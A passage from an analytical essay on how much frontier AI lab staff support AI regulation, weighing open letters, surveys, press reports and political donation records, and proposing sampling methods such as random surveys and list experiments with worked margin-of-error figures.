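The argument works only if supporters of the bill were about as likely to sign as supporters of Altman's return. If 97% of the bill's supporters signed, then the 4.8% of staff who signed represent support from about 5% of staff. If only one supporter in ten signed, 48% of staff supported the bill. There are several reasons to expect that supporters were much less likely to sign in 2024.

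Signing the 2023 letter might have saved a share sale worth millions of dollars to some employees. By contrast, nobody stood to gain a payout from SB 1047, and employees who believed OpenAI's claim that the bill would slow innovation might have expected it to lower the value of their shares.

The risks of signing had also changed, though not all in the same direction. OpenAI's exit terms still put departing employees' equity at risk in November 2023, but no longer did by the time of the SB 1047 letter. Altman said the company had never taken anyone's equity back, Fortune (2024) reported. The terms made threatening to leave in 2023 riskier on paper, but the 2023 signers had their managers' support and a job offer from Microsoft, and the board could not fire 700 of its 770 employees. An OpenAI employee who signed for SB 1047 was publicly contradicting management as part of a small group.

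Organising was also far easier in 2023. That year's letter concerned one company, whose staff were all following the same crisis and whose executives wanted them to sign. Fortune's writer understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft it. In 2024, OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill and had no reason to pass round the letter supporting it.

Staff had less reason in 2024 to think their signatures would affect the outcome. Signers of the 2023 letter were threatening to quit, so every name made the threat more credible, and they expected an answer within days. Signers of the SB 1047 letter were advising a governor who was hearing from many other people. An employee could support the bill and still reasonably doubt that one more name would matter.

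Finally, the letters were about different things. The 2023 letter was about who should run OpenAI and included no position on regulation. Campbell's reasoning suggests that someone could want both Altman back and strict AI laws. Pachocki, who resigned in support of Altman in 2023, signed the July 2026 letter to ask for a way to pace AI development.

The argument is partly right. OpenAI's staff were clearly not too timid or apathetic to sign anything, so the low number of signatures for SB 1047 is evidence against intense majority support for the bill. As in July 2026, though, the low count is not evidence against milder agreement.

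The contrast shows that the share of staff who sign a letter depends on circumstances as well as opinion, and the July 2026 letter helps narrow down which circumstances matter. OpenAI's management backed that letter too, and staff could sign it anonymously, but only about 3% had signed by the end of the first day. Low risk and management's approval are evidently not enough to produce a mass signing. In 2023, staff also faced an emergency that threatened their jobs and savings, and anyone who didn't sign was easy to spot.

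## Surveys, insider reports and political money

Most employees of frontier AI companies have signed none of the letters calling for AI regulation or limits. A survey of a representative sample of lab staff could show what they think about regulation, but a search found none published. The available evidence consists of a survey of lab staff on another subject, two surveys of AI experts in which lab staff are few or hard to identify, some anonymous reporting, and public records of political donations.

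### Surveys

In 2026, AIWI and Coventry University opened an anonymous online survey to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft AI or xAI. The questions cover what concerns employees could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist for disclosing them. Regulation is not among the listed topics. AIWI promised to publish a report, but a web search found none.

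The results could still be useful, because knowing how many employees keep quiet about their concerns would help in guessing how many supporters of a letter don't sign it. But they won't give reliable percentages for the whole workforce. Anyone who finds the survey's web page can start it, so nobody can calculate what fraction of the people invited took part. Every question is optional, even the one asking which company the respondent works for.

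AIWI has to check that respondents are lab employees without learning who they are. It looks at how they reached the survey, watches for odd patterns in how they move through it, asks trivia that only insiders should know and removes contradictory answers. A recent ex-employee could probably pass all these checks. AIWI's privacy promises are also slightly inconsistent, since it says it collects no metadata but also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion". AIWI campaigns against federal preemption of state AI laws, so employees who dislike those laws may be less inclined to take its survey.

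An older survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), asked experts, including staff at AI labs, whether companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks) should adopt each of 50 safety practices. Of the 92 people invited in spring 2023, 51 responded (55%). Of those who answered, 98% agreed that the companies should have third parties audit their models. On a scale from −2 to 2, average agreement across all the practices was 1.54 among lab staff, 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 among academics. The groups did not differ significantly on any single practice.

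Lab staff were the most supportive of the three groups, but there were very few of them. The researchers left groups with fewer than five members out of the comparison, so at least five respondents worked at labs, but the number must have been well below 51. They also chose respondents for their expertise in safety and governance, which most lab employees don't have. Labs had already adopted some of the 50 practices, so staff were partly endorsing what their own employers did. Someone can also agree that a company should hire auditors without wanting a law that requires it. The survey is now mostly of historical interest because, for example, the great majority of Anthropic's current staff joined after it closed.

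The largest recent survey of AI researchers, by contrast, has plenty of respondents but no way to tell which of them work at frontier labs. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in summer 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but only 5.3% of those invited finished it. About 23% of respondents, or 980 people, worked in industry or government. That group includes any frontier lab staff who responded, but no separate results for them were found.

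In that survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. The question allowed only one answer, so the other 97% don't necessarily dismiss that risk. But Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said that Anthropic's staff understand the civilisational stakes well. If he is right, AI researchers in general are a poor stand-in for the people who build frontier models.

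Another 4% named regulation as their main worry, some wanting more of it and some wanting less. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts who, like the public, wanted more regulation. That suggests support for regulation is common in the field, but we can't tell from the survey which laws the experts want or whether lab staff agree with them.

### What insiders tell reporters

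Reporters can reach employees who would never sign a letter, and what these employees say is often the only evidence of what happens inside the companies. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) described a "small cadre" of elite researchers challenging executives and shaping policy at OpenAI and its competitors. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California.

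This is decent evidence that some employees have influence, but OpenAI attributed its policy positions to what it was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash against AI. Influential employees may also be a minority. The researchers in her article have leverage because they are extremely hard to replace, and some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A few dozen such people could change a company's policy even if most of their colleagues disagreed or didn't care.

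In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. But "many" could be a small or large share of staff. Even 2% of the roughly 10,500 OpenAI employees on LinkedIn in July would be about 210 people.

Interviewing more unnamed sources wouldn't solve this. To estimate what share of employees hold a view, we would need to know how many a reporter approached, how they were chosen and how many declined to talk. News stories almost never include this information, and reporters have good reasons to seek out people with something to say. Two stories may also rely on the same few sources without readers knowing. Talking to the press is risky, so employees who do it probably feel more strongly than their colleagues. The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly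 mishandling sensitive information.

Some accounts of the mood inside the labs are second-hand. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* quoted Dan Shipper, who runs a different company, Every, as saying there was "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers".

Statements from named employees are easier to weigh. After Coxon resigned, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted that among AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Marks is well placed to know what senior researchers think, but he gave no figures, and someone who works on AI oversight probably talks most often to colleagues who share his concerns.

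Senior people are over-represented among the signers of the July letter. If Marks is right, the signers are therefore more worried than the typical employee, and we should be more careful about generalising from them. Employees who worry about AI also don't necessarily support regulation. Marks said that companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. An employee with that fear might want strict laws for everyone, or might oppose any law that foreign companies could ignore.

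### Political donations

Political donations have an advantage over interviews because US election filings list donors' names and employers. Giving thousands of dollars is also a stronger sign of commitment than signing a letter. Donations to some candidates can also indicate support for AI regulation specifically. Alex Bores, who ran for Congress in New York, was the main author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Scott Wiener, a congressional candidate in San Francisco, wrote SB 1047.

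Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, analysed federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. The table shows direct donations to the two candidates and gives the number of donors as a share of the July 2026 LinkedIn headcounts.

| Employer | Candidate | Donors | Total | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bores | 45 | $254,000 | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Wiener | 34 | about $200,000 | 0.6% |
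| OpenAI | Bores | 16 | $86,000 | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Wiener | 17 | $93,000 | 0.16% |
| Google DeepMind | Wiener | 4 | about $19,000 | 0.04% |

At Anthropic, about twelve times as many people signed the July letter as gave to Bores, and the two groups overlap. Nicholas Joseph, for instance, signed the letter and gave to both candidates. We can't learn much from donations about staff who neither signed nor donated.

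The dollar totals are even less representative, because a few large gifts dominate them. Transformer lists $5.29 million in individual donations from Anthropic staff to AI-related political groups and candidates. About four-fifths came from six people. One of them, chief executive Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, which backs candidates who support AI safety rules. Mission Local found at least $320,000 in donations from DeepMind staff, of which one software engineer gave $250,000.

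OpenAI shows the same pattern. Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. According to Mission Local, two of the seven gave $205,000 between them, which would leave only about $10,000 from the other five.

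The president in Fearn's headline is Greg Brockman, who with his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that opposes strict AI regulation and spent $6 million against Bores. OpenAI distanced itself from these gifts in June, writing in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI". Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that by the start of October, Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million because it had become "so much of a distraction".

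Staff pressure was probably part of the reason. Some researchers had openly criticised Leading the Future, and Lovely (2026), who obtained internal Slack messages, titled his article *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. "Forced" may be too strong, because Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that the super PAC had reported no new donations that quarter. Other wealthy donors, who didn't have to answer to OpenAI's researchers, had therefore held back too. Even if employees did force Brockman to back down, we don't know how many of them objected.

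Hardly any lab staff seem to have given money to the other side. In Transformer's list of OpenAI donors from June 2026, Brockman is the only one who gave to Leading the Future. This is some evidence that strong opponents of regulation are rarer at OpenAI than strong supporters, but opponents also had less reason to donate. One person can give a candidate at most $7,000 across a primary and a general election, an amount that matters to a congressional campaign but makes almost no difference to a super PAC that started with more than $100 million.

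The filings also leave many people out:

- Federal law bars foreign citizens from donating unless they are permanent US residents. That excludes employees on work visas and most of DeepMind's staff in London.
- Filings need not name people who give a committee less than $200 in total.
- Federal records omit donations to state and local candidates. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, had to search state databases to find Brown's $5,300 gift to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee.
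- Employees with big mortgages or little interest in politics may hold firm views on AI and give nothing.

Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that many of OpenAI's largest donors appeared to work in areas related to safety. It also found that Anthropic donors had given just over $880,000 by the end of March 2026, an average of more than $12,500 each. That implies about 70 donors, or roughly 2% of the workforce at the time. The filings wrongly listed one person as an OpenAI employee on $17,500 of donations, although that person had moved to Anthropic in 2024.

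Not every donation is about AI. Wiener's San Francisco donors may support him for his other policies or because they live in his district. Zhao Li of New York University, who studies corporate political activity, told Mission Local that the donors were "a subset of workers that have strong political opinions".

### A survey that could settle the question

A good survey would draw names at random from each company's full staff list (the sampling frame), so that every employee has a known chance of selection, whether or not they care about AI policy. The company would have to provide the list, but a university or polling firm with no stake in AI legislation should run the survey. It could send each selected employee a single-use link and store the answers separately from the names. This would solve AIWI's verification problem, because only employees would receive a link, and the employer would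 never see individual answers.

Survey questions should name specific policies. For example, they could ask whether the law should require independent audits of frontier models, or require companies to report serious security incidents to the federal government. A general question such as "Do you want more regulation?" would group people who want copyright rules with people who want a halt to AI development. Some questions should mention a downside of the policy, such as a three-month delay to the company's next model. Executives should answer the same questions, so readers can see whether staff disagree with their leaders or only with the company's lobbyists.

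The sample need not be large. If 400 randomly chosen people at Anthropic answered, out of the 5,567 employees on LinkedIn, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) × √((5,567 − 400) / (5,567 − 1)) ≈ 0.047

or about 4.7 percentage points either way. The 0.5s represent an evenly split workforce, which gives the widest margin. The second square root narrows it slightly because 400 people are a noticeable fraction of the company.

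Reporting results by role would require more respondents. If only 50 of the 400 worked on safety, the margin of error for that group would be about 14 points. Researchers should invite extra people from small teams, or invite everyone, and then weight the answers to match the workforce. They should not publish results for groups so small that colleagues could guess who said what.

Non-response is a bigger problem than sample size. Suppose the survey invites 667 people, 400 of them (60%) answer, and 280 of those (70%) support a policy. Those 280 supporters are 42% of the people invited. The 267 who didn't answer might all oppose the policy or all support it, so support among everyone invited could be anywhere from 42% to 82%, before allowing for the margin of error. Inviting more people would shrink the margin of error but wouldn't narrow this range if 60% still responded.

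The extremes are unlikely, since people ignore surveys for many reasons unrelated to their opinions. If half of the non-respondents supported the policy, the overall figure would be 62%. A higher response rate would narrow the range. With 90% responding, it would be 63% to 73%, compared with 5% to 98% at the 7.6% response rate that O'Donovan and colleagues reported. Paid time to answer and a few reminders would help raise the response rate. Intensive follow-up of a random sample of non-respondents would help show whether their views differ.

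If a company refused to share its staff list, a secret ballot would be a reasonable second choice. Employees would vote for or against a named proposal, and the organisers would publish the turnout and the number of votes on each side. Unlike a letter, the ballot would record opposition, and voters would have less to fear from their employer. But turnout might be low, and people who feel strongly would still be the most likely to vote.

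Another option is a list experiment, which estimates how many people hold a view without asking anyone to reveal theirs. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, and each person reports how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other group does the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as "My company should support the auditing bill." If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 50% support the bill.

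This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. If employees' answers typically differ by about one statement, 400 respondents would give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A margin of 5 points would require roughly 6,100 respondents, more than Anthropic employs. A list experiment would therefore be more useful as a check on an ordinary survey, to see whether employees answer differently when nobody can tell what they said.
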